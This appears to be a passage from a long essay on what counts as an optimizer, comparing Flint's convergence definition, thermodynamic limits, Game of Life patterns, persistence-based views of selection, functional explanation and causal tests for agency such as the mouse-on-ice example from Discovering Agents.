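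But this argument also rules out the ball. A one-kilogram ball that rolls down from a height of one metre turns about 9.8 joules of energy into heat. At room temperature, atoms can share that heat in so many ways that the arrangements with the ball at the bottom outnumber those with the ball at the top by a factor of 1 followed by about 10²¹ zeros. So if we count arrangements of atoms, the target set takes up nearly the whole basin here too. To keep the ball as an example, Flint has to count only its positions and velocities. But then we can also count only the temperatures along the metal bar, and an even temperature becomes a small target.

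A better reply is to accept that these are all optimizing systems but say that some are much weaker. Dovetail takes this position in *Defining optimization* and regards agents as the more interesting class of optimizers. Flint describes a continuum that starts with the ball alone. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome more obstacles. For example, the robot could lift the ball over a barrier across the slope that would otherwise stop it.

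The continuum does not rank every pair of systems. One reader noted that a metal bar still conducts heat after we remove a tiny piece, while deleting a tiny piece of an AI program may disable it completely. The bar tolerates more damage, but the program may cope with far more obstacles in its surroundings. We would have to decide which perturbations matter before saying which system is more robust.

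Weak optimizers also blur the line between optimizing systems and stable things. A bottle cap springs back when squeezed slightly, so it is an optimizing system with respect to its own shape. The excited carbon nucleus that settles into carbon-12 also moves from a less stable state to a more stable one. Many things last partly because they recover from small disturbances, so by Flint's test a rock and a tree differ in how much disturbance each can recover from.

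The reviewer also objects that the definition leaves out learning. An agent can pursue a goal in many environments without knowing in advance which one it will be in, whereas a ball reaches the bottom of a valley only because of that valley's shape. The reviewer worries that studying the risks of optimization in general would group pandemics and runaway global warming with AI, although they require very different solutions. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems but doesn't explain what sets them apart.

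Other cases suggest that the definition is too narrow. Suppose a program has to find the lowest point of x² − 6x + 10. The slope is 2x − 6, which is zero when x is 6 ÷ 2, so the program can calculate the answer, 3, in one step, without gradually improving an estimate. If we change the 6 to an 8 just before the division, the program gives 4 and never corrects the error.

One could reply that the computer still moves through a series of physical states, and that its output cell ends up containing 3 whatever number it held before. But by that standard, a program that adds two and two is also an optimizing system. The first program seems to be an optimizer because its answer is better than the alternatives, which Flint's test does not measure.

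Another reader imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in a certain position, but that would not put the pieces back if someone moved them. It might be very good at keeping people away from the board. But considering only the positions of the pieces, its target set is the same as its basin, so Flint's definition classifies it the same way as a bottle cap. Arguably, preventing disturbances should count as optimization, just as recovering from them does.

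### What convergence costs

The exact state of a closed system without friction cannot converge in the way Flint describes, which raises a question about the physics of the ball and the metal bar. By Liouville's theorem, a region of such a system's state space may change shape as the states in it evolve, but its volume stays the same, so the states in a basin cannot all end up in a target set with a smaller volume.

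If pucks slide without friction from starting positions between 0 and 1 metre, at velocities between 1 and 2 metres per second, their possible starting states fill a square with an area of 1 on a graph of position against velocity. After ten seconds, the slowest pucks are at positions between 10 and 11 metres, and the fastest are between 20 and 21. The possible states now fill a long slanted strip, which still has an area of 1.

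If we could track every atom, each starting state of a ball in a real valley would still lead to a different final state. The ball's position and velocity converge, but friction passes its energy to atoms in the ground and the air, whose states are not on the graph. A one-kilogram ball released from one metre up produces about 9.8 joules of heat, and one released from half a metre produces about 4.9 joules. The two balls end up in the same place but leave their surroundings in different states.

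Flint describes optimizing systems as physically closed, so his definition can apply only to some of their variables. The rest of the system has to absorb the differences that disappear from those variables. Flint suggests this restriction elsewhere in the essay, where he writes that "some part of the universe" moves toward the target.

In *algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* (2025), Daniel C describes three ways an agent can make a system converge, which lowers the system's *entropy* (roughly the logarithm of the number of states it might be in). The agent can release waste heat into the environment, record information in its own memory, or use information it already has.

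A coin illustrates the two methods that use information. Suppose a robot with a blank notebook finds a coin that might show heads or tails, writes down which it is, and turns the coin to heads if necessary. The coin now has only one possible state, but the number of possible states of the notebook has gone from one to two. If the robot had already written down which side was up, there would have been two possible combinations of coin and notebook both before and after it turned the coin. The robot would then have removed the uncertainty about the coin without adding any to its notebook.

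A notebook eventually fills up, and erasing it releases heat. By Landauer's principle, the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Convergence therefore usually releases heat. Flint's square-root program reaches one answer from a huge number of possible starting estimates, each stored in 64 bits. Losing the starting value therefore requires releasing at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is negligible compared with the 20 joules or so that a laptop uses every second.

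Calculations like these usually assign probabilities to the states a system might be in. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) prove versions of Landauer's principle and the second law of thermodynamics using a measure of entropy that applies to a single physical state. This measure is based on how much information a computer would need to describe the state. Daniel C argues that with this measure, the capacity to optimize is an objective feature of the world, because a robot's free memory doesn't depend on what an observer believes about it.

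Convergence also lasts only for a limited time. If we sealed Flint's builders in their chamber for long enough, the power would run out, the house would decay, and only a uniform gas would remain. Flint suggests either assuming an outside power source or requiring the system to move toward its target only up to a certain time.

In a comment on *Consider using reversible automata for alignment research* (2022), Altair makes the stronger claim that long-term optimization is impossible in a world with a finite number of states and reversible rules, meaning that every state has exactly one predecessor. Such a world goes around a loop of states and visits each one equally often, so no good state gets more time than a bad one. In *Types of systems that could be useful for agent foundations*, he suggests that we also can't optimize the state of a system whose dynamics thoroughly mix its state space.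 Dovetail concludes that optimization may be a temporary property of a trajectory, though a temporary result, such as a house, can still last a long time by human standards.

### Optimization in the Game of Life

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) tried to make Flint's ideas precise in a much simpler world, John Conway's Game of Life. The game takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are.

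These rules produce patterns that resemble several of Flint's examples. A block of four live cells stays as it is, like a bottle cap. A glider is a group of five cells that moves diagonally across the grid. Like a satellite, it does not return to its old path if something knocks it off course. An eater can absorb a glider that arrives along the right path and then return to its original shape. Krakovna and Kumar compare the eater to the ball in the valley because different starting boards end in the same state, with only the eater left. Their counterpart to the ball with a robot is a hypothetical eater that would move around looking for patterns to consume.

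They call the rest of the board a *context* and call any set of boards a *property*. A pattern is robust for a property within a set of contexts if the board eventually reaches a state with that property in every one of them. For example, the contexts could be boards with one glider heading for the eater, and the property could be that only the eater remains. A pattern looks more like an optimizer if it is robust in more contexts or for a narrower property. Its basin of attraction for a property is the largest set of contexts in which it is robust.

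In this definition, every perturbation is part of the board's initial state. Nobody changes a cell later, but the initial state can include a glider that will hit the pattern after a thousand steps. The definition therefore doesn't need an experimenter outside the world, although Krakovna and Kumar think that some outside interventions have no equivalent on the board.

A pattern is retargetable for a set of goals if, for each goal, a small change to the pattern makes it robust for that goal in the same contexts. A glider gun, which keeps producing gliders, is one example because we can rotate it to fire into any quarter of the board. Another is a pattern that works as a general computer, because we can change its output by changing its input.

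Krakovna and Kumar suspect that retargetability may conflict with robustness, and we can see why in the computer. If changing its input gives it a new target, then anything on the board that changes the input can divert it from its old target. Flint's robot has the same weakness, because an accident could alter the memory cells that we can use to give it a new goal.

The exact definitions did not remove the problem of trivial targets. Krakovna and Kumar originally counted the empty board as an optimizing system, because a few scattered live cells die out and leave the board empty again. They withdrew the example after realizing that any finite pattern survives the addition of such cells in the empty space around it, so every finite pattern would count as an optimizing system. A commenter replied that this may be harmless if we can treat distant parts of the board as independent systems. Krakovna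 and Kumar also left open how to measure the size of a property or a set of contexts, which we would need to do to say how strongly a pattern optimizes.

Robust patterns seem to be rare in the Game of Life. Another commenter explained that changing almost anything in a typical pattern makes it fall apart into debris. A block of four cells can regrow any one that we delete, but it may not survive if we add a live cell next to it. At the time of the discussion, nobody knew whether any pattern could recover from a change to any single cell.

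Altair points out that the rules of the Game of Life, unlike our physics, are not reversible, since two different boards can lead to the same next board. This matters for convergence because an eater can absorb a glider without leaving any trace, anywhere on the board, of when it arrived. Altair recommends studying reversible alternatives, such as a set of rules called Critters. In a reversible world, when two moving patterns collide, some live cells must eventually leave the area. An eater there could not make gliders disappear, because something would have to carry away the information about what it had absorbed.

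## The view that optimization is a form of persistence

A rock that stays in one piece and a species that keeps replacing its dead both persist. Some biologists, chemists and cyberneticists think optimization is a form of persistence. If they are right, Yudkowsky's third reason for finding something in the world (optimization) is a version of his first (stability).

In the second chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), *The replicators*, Richard Dawkins describes Darwin's survival of the fittest as a special case of a more general law, the survival of the stable. Salt forms cubes and soap bubbles form spheres because those arrangements are stable. On the early Earth, stable molecules accumulated as unstable ones fell apart, and Dawkins counts this as the earliest form of natural selection.

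Dawkins does not think selection for stability alone went very far. Shaking atoms together might produce a molecule of a few dozen atoms, but a human body has more than 10²⁷, and the universe is not old enough for one to have formed that way. He therefore introduces the replicator, which he describes as a new kind of stability. A variety of replicator becomes common if its molecules last long, copy themselves often or copy themselves accurately. One that makes a copy every hour will soon outnumber one that makes a copy every week, even if its molecules break up much sooner. Differences in accuracy take longer to have an effect. If one type gets every tenth copy wrong and another only every hundredth, the second will outnumber the first by about ten to one after 50 rounds of copying.

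The argument depends on a wide meaning of "stable". Dawkins applies the word to anything permanent enough or common enough to deserve a name, which includes both the Matterhorn and raindrops. But the Matterhorn is there because it lasts, while raindrops are common because clouds keep making them. Fast copying makes more of something, so it resembles the raindrop case more than the mountain. If we call both mountains and raindrops stable, natural selection becomes a case of survival of the stable by definition. We would still want a separate name for things that are common because earlier things of the same kind made them.

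W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, had already made a more general argument without mentioning replicators. In *Principles of the self-organizing system* (1962), he observes that systems in general go to equilibrium. Most of a system's states are not equilibria, so a system that settles down goes from many possible states to few. It leaves some states and sticks to others, which Ashby regards as selection in a purely objective sense. He concludes that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection" (quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web, *PRINCIPLE OF SELF-ORGANIZATION*). He expected any isolated, deterministic system with unchanging laws to develop organisms adapted to their environments.

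Ashby's argument leaves out how long this takes. Suppose the 100-digit world draws a fresh string at every step but stops for good when the best string comes up. The best string is then the only equilibrium, and the world will certainly end up there. By Ashby's standard, it has selected one string out of 2¹⁰⁰, just as cumulative search does. But it needs about 2¹⁰⁰ draws, where the search needs about 450 flips. (A deterministic version could go through all the strings in a fixed, jumbled order, which would only halve the wait.)

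### Populations that outlast their members

The chemist Addy Pross has tried to specify what kind of stability living things have. Pascal and Pross (2015), in *Stability and its manifestation in the chemical and biological worlds*, distinguish stability in energy from stability in time. A mixture of hydrogen and oxygen is unstable in energy, because the gases can react to form water and release heat, but it may last almost indefinitely if it stays cool and nothing sets it off. Pascal and Pross consider stability in time more basic, and propose a *persistence principle*: systems tend to change from less persistent forms into more persistent ones. They reason that a changing system keeps changing until it reaches a form that lasts.

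*Dynamic kinetic stability* is Pross's term for the persistence of a population whose members are constantly replaced. A river similarly keeps its shape while its water changes. If there are *X* replicators and *M* units of building material, *X* changes by *kMX* − *gX* per day, where *k* measures how fast the replicators copy and *g* how fast they break up. The population holds steady when *kM* equals *g*.

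One population can outlast another even if its members are less durable. Suppose a sturdy replicator lasts ten days on average and makes 0.01 copies a day for each unit of material available, so it needs ten units to replace its losses. A fragile one lasts one day on average but makes 0.2 copies a day per unit, so it needs only five. Once the fragile replicators have used up all but five units, the sturdy ones make only half the copies they need and die out. In the 1960s, the biologist Sol Spiegelman found that when an enzyme copied a virus's RNA in a test tube, much shorter strands that copied faster replaced the original RNA.

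Pascal and Pross conclude that Darwin's theory is the biological case of the persistence principle. They also describe the principle as logically true, almost an axiom, which limits what it can explain. Competition also doesn't always favour the population that would last longer. Suppose a mutant microbe in a sealed flask grows twice as fast as its relatives but wastes half the sugar it takes in. It displaces them, and the microbes in the flask then starve sooner than they would have without the mutant. If we call the mutant more persistent because it outlasted its rivals, "more persistent" just means that it left more copies, and the principle no longer explains why it won.

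### Survival without copying

Other writers focus on persistence without requiring copying. In *Causal Processes, Fitness, and the Differential Persistence of Lineages* (2008), the philosopher Frédéric Bouchard proposes measuring fitness by how long lineages persist, with clonal plants, colonies and ecosystems in mind. This measure is attractive for organisms like Pando, a quaking aspen in Utah whose genetically identical trunks grow from one root system and cover about 40 hectares. Pando can do well for thousands of years by spreading and replacing trunks, and it is unclear whether a new trunk counts as offspring or growth.

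The biologist W. Ford Doolittle applies a similar idea to Gaia, the system formed by all life on Earth and its environment. Dawkins and others had objected that natural selection could not have adapted Gaia to anything, because there is only one Gaia and it has no offspring. Doolittle replies that selection can work through survival alone.

Suppose 1,000 planets have life, and half of them have a feature that lowers the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% per million years. After 100 million years, life survives on about 183 planets with the feature and 66 without it. The share of living planets with the feature has risen from 50% to 73%, although no planet has reproduced.

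But three quarters of the living planets are gone, and the process has created nothing that wasn't there at the start. If a planet needed many independent features at once, selection by survival would depend on luck, as blind drawing does. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith considers selection without multiplication a low-powered process at best, for much the same reason.

Doolittle answers that the survivors also change. A biosphere that has lasted longer has had more time to gain features that help it last. But he expects most of these features to come from ordinary natural selection among the organisms inside it, so much of the explanation still depends on copying at that lower level. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, defend the Gaia hypothesis but call selection by survival almost a tautology unless the surviving things change. They also think it makes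 no difference to an explanation whether biologists agree to call it Darwinian.

### A proposed law of increasing function

Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues tried to describe minerals, stars and organisms with a single law in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (2023). They distinguish three things that selection favors. *Static persistence* is the ability to stay unchanged, as a crystal does. *Dynamic persistence* is the ability of a process to keep going while energy flows through it. *Novelty generation* is the ability to explore new configurations, some of which do something new.

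*Functional information* has the same formula as bits of optimization but ranks configurations by how well they perform some function. Wong, Hazen and colleagues propose a law that functional information increases when many configurations of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. They list novelty generation separately from both kinds of persistence, which suggests that persistence alone is not enough to produce new forms.

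Arthur reads the proposal as a law of growing structural complexity and objects that selection often favours simpler things. Some genomes get shorter, and fish that live in dark caves lose their eyes. This is a good objection to Pascal and Pross, who expect replicators to become more persistent mainly by becoming more complex. It is weaker against Wong and Hazen, because a short RNA strand can have high functional information if very few sequences copy as fast. Their problem is that somebody has to choose the function. When a cave fish loses its eyes, its functional information falls if the function is seeing and may rise if the function is saving energy.

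### Selection in a population of one

Arthur's *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* develops the persistence view with more mathematics and removes the need for a population. The main example is a combination lock with 23 wheels, each showing one of 26 letters. The target is Dawkins's line from *Hamlet*. There is only one lock, and nothing copies it. Arthur calculates that if we spin every wheel once a second, it will take about 10²⁵ years to get the line. If we leave the correct letters alone and spin only the others, it takes minutes.

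If each of *L* letters has a chance *p* of coming up right on a spin, finding them all in any order takes an average of about (ln *L* + 0.577)/*p* spins, or a minute and a half for the lock. Finding them in order from left to right takes an average of *L*/*p* − (*L* − 1) spins, or a little under ten minutes. Arthur's simulations with a four-letter alphabet, averaging 200 searches for each point, agreed with both formulas for a single sequence. When many sequences searched at once, blind guessing could be faster for short targets, but cumulative search became faster as the targets got longer.

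Arthur argues that natural selection is one kind of cumulative selection. In one model of animals and their gut microbes, all the hosts release their microbes into a common pool, and the next generation picks up a random sample. Offspring don't resemble their parents in how many microbes they carry, so the usual conditions for natural selection fail. But the average number of microbes stays close to what it was a generation earlier, and Arthur counts that as enough memory for cumulative selection. There would be no cumulative selection if life on a planet repeatedly collapsed and restarted from nothing, but there could be if some species survived each collapse in sheltered places.

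The weakest part of the argument is the link between persistence and ordinary natural selection. Arthur treats a whole population as the system and the share *p* of members with an advantageous trait as its state. If the advantage is *s*, the share grows by about *sp*(1 − *p*) per generation, so the time the population spends near any given share is proportional to 1/(*sp*(1 − *p*)), which is the same for *p* and 1 − *p*. A population of finches in which 1% have the better beak is therefore just as persistent as one in which 99% have it, yet selection moves the population from 1% to 99% and not back. This direction comes from the difference in reproduction, which the persistence of the population's state does not capture.

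### Durable strings and durable digits

The 100-digit world meets Arthur's three conditions (random variation, unequal durations and memory) if we flip one random digit at a time and let each correct digit double the time until the next flip. The memory condition holds because successive strings differ in duration by only a factor of two. If each string were drawn afresh, they would differ by a factor of 32 or more about half the time.

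Yet the best string is present (2/3)¹⁰⁰ of the time, the same share as with fresh draws. Each flip is equally likely to hit any digit, correct or not, so in the long run every string gets the same number of visits. A good string lasts longer before its next flip, but that flip is no more likely to improve it. At 67 correct digits, about two out of three flips make the string worse, and at 99 correct digits, 99 out of 100 do.

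Arthur avoids this problem in the lock by giving each wheel its own chance of changing. Correct letters change less often than wrong ones, or not at all, so most changes happen to wrong letters. This is not explicit in the three conditions, although the speed depends on it.

Suppose the factor is 99 instead of two, and compare two versions. In the first, each correct digit makes the whole string last 99 times as long. In the second, each correct digit itself lasts 99 times as long as a wrong one. The best string's long-run share is 37% in both. In the second version, a string that starts with 50 wrong digits becomes the best string after about six times the average life of a wrong digit. In the first, getting there still takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ flips, and the waits between flips are very long. Even a string with 50 correct digits waits 99⁵⁰ times as long between flips as the worst string does.

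So we can't tell from the long-run share of a result whether anything searched for it. Someone who looked at both worlds in the very distant future would find the same mix of strings.

### Durable parts that get used again

Adler (2026), in *How Information Evolves*, simulates how durable things become parts of other things, using a pool of strings made from the letters A, B and C. In each generation, five single letters enter the pool, strings at the end of their lifetimes leave it, and the program makes 100 new strings, each by joining two picked at random. ABCABA lasts 100 generations, ABA and ABC last 50, AB and BC last 30, and every other string lasts one. The program picks durable strings more often because they make up more of the pool, even though it has no rule favoring them.

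Adler compares this to a genetic algorithm, in which higher-scoring candidates are more likely to become parents. Here a string's lifetime serves as its score. In a control run where every string lasted one generation, the pool had an entropy of about six bits, equivalent to 64 equally common strings. With unequal lifetimes, entropy fell to about four bits (16 strings). Entropy rose and fell in cycles because similar long strings formed and expired together. When the program recombined pieces of strings instead of joining whole ones, entropy fell more smoothly to about three bits.

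The control makes the effect of unequal lifetimes hard to judge. Giving every string a lifetime of one generation removes the differences between lifetimes, but it also prevents anything from lasting. Giving every string 30 generations would be a fairer comparison. Adler's chosen lifetimes also make the search easy. AB and BC last long enough to grow into ABA and ABC, which last even longer, and joining ABC to ABA produces the most durable string of all.

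Adler's claim that this happens without replication is also doubtful. When the published algorithm joins two parents, it puts a copy of each in the new string and leaves the originals in the pool, whereas real molecules that combine are no longer available separately. Only five letters enter the pool per generation, but the 100 new strings together contain at least 200. Adler acknowledges that the parents in the chemical version act as templates, and a molecule that acts as a template for copies of its own parts is already close to a replicator.

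The chemical version starts from simple molecules and fragments, including methane, amines and benzene, and runs for 1,000 generations, each with 200 interactions. A formula gives each molecule a lifetime of 1 to 40 generations. It adds 0.8 generations for every atom other than hydrogen, with a penalty beyond 30 atoms, and adjusts for features such as rings and electric charge. The number of different compounds rose above 200 and then fell to about 50. By the end, one compound made up about half of the pool (Adler gives both 54% and 45%), and the next most common made up 15% to 18%.

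The second compound was an enlarged version of the first. By the formula, it should have lasted slightly longer, yet it was only about a third as common. How common each compound was must therefore have depended on how often the pool produced it as well as how long it lasted. Adler says the work still needs statistics from repeated runs, as well as lifetimes based on real chemistry.

Durable parts can indeed speed things up, as the 100-digit world shows. Suppose the best string consists of ten different blocks of ten digits each, and random ten-digit blocks keep arriving in a pool. A block survives if it belongs to the best string and breaks up at once otherwise. A random block has a 1/1,024 chance of matching any particular one of the ten, so collecting the whole set takes about 3,000 blocks on average.

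The blocks also have to get into the right order. Suppose they meet in random pairs, stick together if they belong next to each other in that order, and otherwise separate unharmed. When *m* pieces are left, a meeting has a 1/*m* chance of success. Ignoring spare copies, completing the string takes 10 + 9 + … + 2 = 54 meetings on average, which brings the total to just over 3,000 steps. If the complete string were durable but its blocks were not, the best string would again be practically impossible to find.

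### What is left of the disagreement

Yudkowsky could accept all of this and say that it supports his view. In the world of blocks, later attempts start from earlier successes, so the search is cumulative. Persistence becomes powerful only once it changes what the system tries next. Similarly, Adler (2026) says in a follow-up paper, *Evolutionary Systems Thinking*, that unequal lifetimes alone can concentrate a population on fewer forms, but that the evolutionary effect is stronger when those forms change what can arise or last afterwards.

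A defender of the persistence view can reply that memory is a kind of persistence. A correct digit, a gene and an engineer's drawing are useful to a search because they last until the next attempt. This seems right, and it means that no cumulative search could work in a world where nothing lasted. But things can also last without helping any search, as when durable strings change by random flips.

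Optimization can also aim at something other than durability. An engineer who improves a firework wants it to burn up in a few seconds, in the right colours. The design and the engineer's record of what worked outlast the firework, so the persistence view can explain how the engineer kept the improvements. It cannot explain why they were improvements without mentioning colour and timing.

The two views still disagree about stars. Helium accumulates in a star's core because it lasts, and some of it then becomes carbon, which also lasts and can become oxygen. In the most massive stars, this continues up to elements around iron, whose nuclei are among the most tightly bound. Each step uses durable products of earlier steps, and the later products are more tightly bound. On the persistence view, this looks like a weak form of what evolution does. Yudkowsky would say that no search is going on,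 because a helium nucleus doesn't produce slightly different helium nuclei, some of which do better.

Even if stars and evolution differ only in degree, the difference is very large. Only about 250 kinds of nucleus are stable, so singling out one of them takes about eight bits, while singling out one DNA sequence of 1,000 letters takes 2,000 bits. Someone who thinks the difference is only one of degree still has to explain this gap. Part of the explanation is that a gene can change by one letter and keep the other 999, while a nucleus has very few similar stable nuclei to change into.

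## The view that an optimizer acts because of its effects

Some philosophers and AI researchers think that an optimizer, unlike a stable thing or an accident, does what it does because of the effects. Stable things and accidents can have effects too, but on this view those effects don't explain them. For example, an engineer who wants a red firework adds a strontium salt because strontium burns red. The colour appears only when the firework goes off, yet it explains why the engineer added the salt.

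In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright turned the idea into a definition of function. As *Functional explanation* restates it, the function of X is to do Y if X is there because it does Y, and Y results from X being there. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because of the pumping, not the noise. Helium makes balloons rise, but that isn't why helium exists.

The definition seems to put the effect before the cause. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes the philosopher Robert Cummins's objection that what a heart does is "causally irrelevant to its presence". A heart can't pump until it exists, so its pumping can't have produced it.

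The usual reply is that the pumping of earlier hearts led to yours. It kept your ancestors alive long enough to have children, who inherited the genes for building hearts. The firework engineer chose strontium because of a prior belief that it burns red, and that belief explains the choice even if the salt gets damp and never burns. Past selection and foresight both let an effect explain a thing while every cause still comes before its effect. Wright's definition doesn't specify which of the two is involved, so William Harvey could say in 1616 what the heart is for, more than two centuries before Darwin explained how pumping could have led to hearts.

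### Pebbles, leaks and crystals

*Functional explanation* argues that the first condition is too weak, using the example of a pebble. In a well-known version, a pebble props up a larger rock in a fast stream, and the rock's weight keeps the water from carrying the pebble away. The pebble is there because it holds up the rock, so by Wright's definition holding up the rock is its function, but most people would say that the pebble just got stuck.

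Another philosopher, Christopher Boorse, imagined a scientist who notices a break in a hose full of chlorine. The gas knocks him out before he can repair it. The break remains because it lets out gas, but letting out gas is not its function.

In both cases an effect explains why something stays, not how it came about. The pebble is a stable thing that happens to be stable because of one of its own effects. A common repair requires that earlier things of the same kind had the effect and that selection favoured them for it. This excludes the pebble, which has no ancestors that held up rocks, and the break in the hose, which has no ancestors. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, observes that much of the work since Wright has effectively refined his idea in this way, even where the writers would deny it.

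The repaired version has its own counterexample. Mark Bedau imagined a lifeless world in which a population of crystals undergoes natural selection, and argued that nothing there has a function. This is a problem for a theory of function if functions have to be good for something, but it matters much less for a theory of optimization. The crystals could rank higher and higher by how well they spread, and this would count as optimization even if nobody benefited.

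### An action that happens because of where it leads

In *(A → B) → A*, Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, expresses the idea as the formula in the title. A is an action, B is a result, and A → B means that A leads to B. The whole formula means that A happens *because* it leads to B.

We can also read it as describing a procedure that takes a list of what each available action would lead to and returns one of the actions. Suppose a commuter expects the bridge to take 20 minutes, the tunnel 30 and the ferry 45. Given this list, the procedure returns "bridge". If roadworks raise the bridge estimate to 60 minutes, it returns "tunnel" instead.

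One reader of the essay pointed out that the result the commuter aims at can differ from the one they get. If a lorry overturns on the bridge five minutes after the commuter leaves home, the trip takes an hour. The commuter still took the bridge because they expected the trip to take 20 minutes, so the explanation doesn't require a later event to cause an earlier one.

The procedure also has to give the same answer for some different lists. If each of the three routes is either on time or late, there are eight possible lists but only three possible answers.

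A commuter who takes the bridge every day, regardless of the listed travel times, technically follows a procedure of this form too, since a list goes in and a route comes out. Garrabrant's causal reading of the arrows excludes this commuter, because the travel times don't cause the choice. But on a normal day both commuters take the bridge, so we can't tell them apart by watching.

### Predicting the end of a chess game

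In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky looks for a difference in what an observer can predict. He imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky can't predict either player's moves. The best he can do is guess the strongest move himself, which gives the same guess for both players in any given position. Yet he confidently expects the game to end in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won.

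Similarly, when a friend drives him to the airport through a strange city, he can't predict which way the car will turn at the next junction, but he knows it will end up at the airport. He doesn't even need to know where the trip starts, only that the friend wants to get him there and can. Astronomers, by contrast, predict an eclipse by working forward from the current positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon.

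The first reader to comment objected that we can't predict a pinball's path off the bumpers either, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader replied that for the pinball it is enough to know the odds at each bounce, whereas for Kasparov we also have to know that he is trying to win. That isn't quite right, because anyone who knew the exact odds of every move in every position could work out Kasparov's chances without considering his goals. But we never have those odds. We can predict where the pinball will end up from the crude rule that it tends to go down after each bounce, but we can't predict who will win a chess game from the equally crude rule that strong players make sensible-looking moves.

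A third reader compared Kasparov to a thermostat. We can predict that the room will stay near 20 degrees without knowing when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. It is therefore fairly common to be able to predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it, and this is roughly what Flint's convergence looks like to an observer who can't follow the details.

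We can distinguish Kasparov from the pinball by changing what their moves lead to. If the organisers announce before the game that the player who gets checkmated wins, Kasparov will play differently, but if the owner of the pinball machine announces that losing the ball scores a million points, the ball will bounce as before.

### The mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a formal test. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. Its main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can aim left or right, but the floor is icy, so it lands where it aims 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10% of the time.

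If the mouse aims right, it can get the cheese in two ways. It can land on the right when the cheese is there (0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675), or slip to the left when the cheese is there (0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025). Aiming right therefore gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, compared with 30% for aiming left.

| Lands where it aims | Cheese is on the right | Gets cheese if it aims right | Gets cheese if it aims left | Better choice |
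|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% | Right |
| 75% | 60% | 55% | 45% | Right |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% | Left |
| 25% | 10% | 70% | 30% | Right |

Now suppose we replace the mouse with a clockwork toy that always aims right. In the original set-up it does exactly what the mouse does and is just as successful. If we move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and give the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse switches sides and still succeeds 70% of the time. The toy's success drops to 30%. (Moving the cheese from 90% to 60% would tell us nothing, because right is still the better choice.)

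An ordinary causal graph of this world has three variables, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets cheese. The same graph fits the toy, so Kenton and colleagues add a second layer, in which each variable has a *mechanism* that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanisms are the mouse's rule for choosing, the slipperiness of the ice and the odds for the cheese. For the mouse, arrows run from the slipperiness and the cheese odds to the rule for choosing, while the toy's graph has no such arrows.

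These arrows seem to run backward, since the mouse chooses before it slips and before it finds any cheese. They make sense over repeated trials, because a change to a mechanism applies on every trial, so the mouse can learn about it from earlier trials and adjust. If we instead pick up the mouse on one trial and put it in the left square, we change its position but not the mechanism, and the mouse has no chance to prepare.

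An arrow into the rule for choosing isn't enough to make something an agent. Suppose the cheese hangs from a beam that tilts the floor toward the side where there is usually more of it, and a toy on wheels rolls downhill. The toy's direction now depends on where the cheese is likely to be, much as the mouse's does. To tell them apart, we can cut the link between direction and final position, for example by carrying both to a random square whichever way they set off. The mouse was tracking the cheese because of where its choice led, so once it learns that its choice makes no difference, it has no reason to continue. The toy still rolls toward the lower side, because its direction never depended on where it would end up.

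We can identify the mouse's goal by making a similar cut between its position and the cheese. If we hand out cheese at random, wherever the mouse lands, it stops adjusting to the ice, so it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. It would still adjust to the odds of getting cheese even if getting cheese led to nothing further, so Kenton and colleagues label the cheese as the goal.

The procedure provably recovers the correct graph if several assumptions hold. The agents must always choose the best option, and experimenters must be able to change each mechanism at will and let the agents know about the change. A real mouse meets these conditions only roughly. The procedure also wrongly treats two agents as one when they share a goal, as when a robot tries to help a person get what they want.

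The extra layer can show influence that is missing from an ordinary graph. Researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, not for actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change what users like. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and so what the system recommends. The system is then adapting to its own influence on people, even though it appears to have no reason to in the original graph.

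### Four things that are not mice

Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. If we widen the pipe, the rock doesn't grow. The pebble in the stream fails the test in the same way. If the current gets stronger, the pebble doesn't wedge itself in at a better angle, and the water carries it off.

A *lightning strike* can start a forest fire that clears the ground for seedlings. If heavy rain soaks the forest so that lightning no longer starts fires, any lightning will still hit the same trees. A new tree that towers over the rest will attract more strikes, whether or not it can burn. Like the toy on the sloping floor, the lightning responds to its surroundings but not to the strike's effects.

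The thermostat is a harder case. Suppose someone replaces the heater with an air conditioner, so the switch now cools the room. When the room drops to 18 degrees, the thermostat turns the machine on, the room gets colder, and the machine stays on. The thermostat recovers from an open window, as Flint requires, because the window changes only the temperature. It fails the causal test because replacing the heater changes what its switch does.

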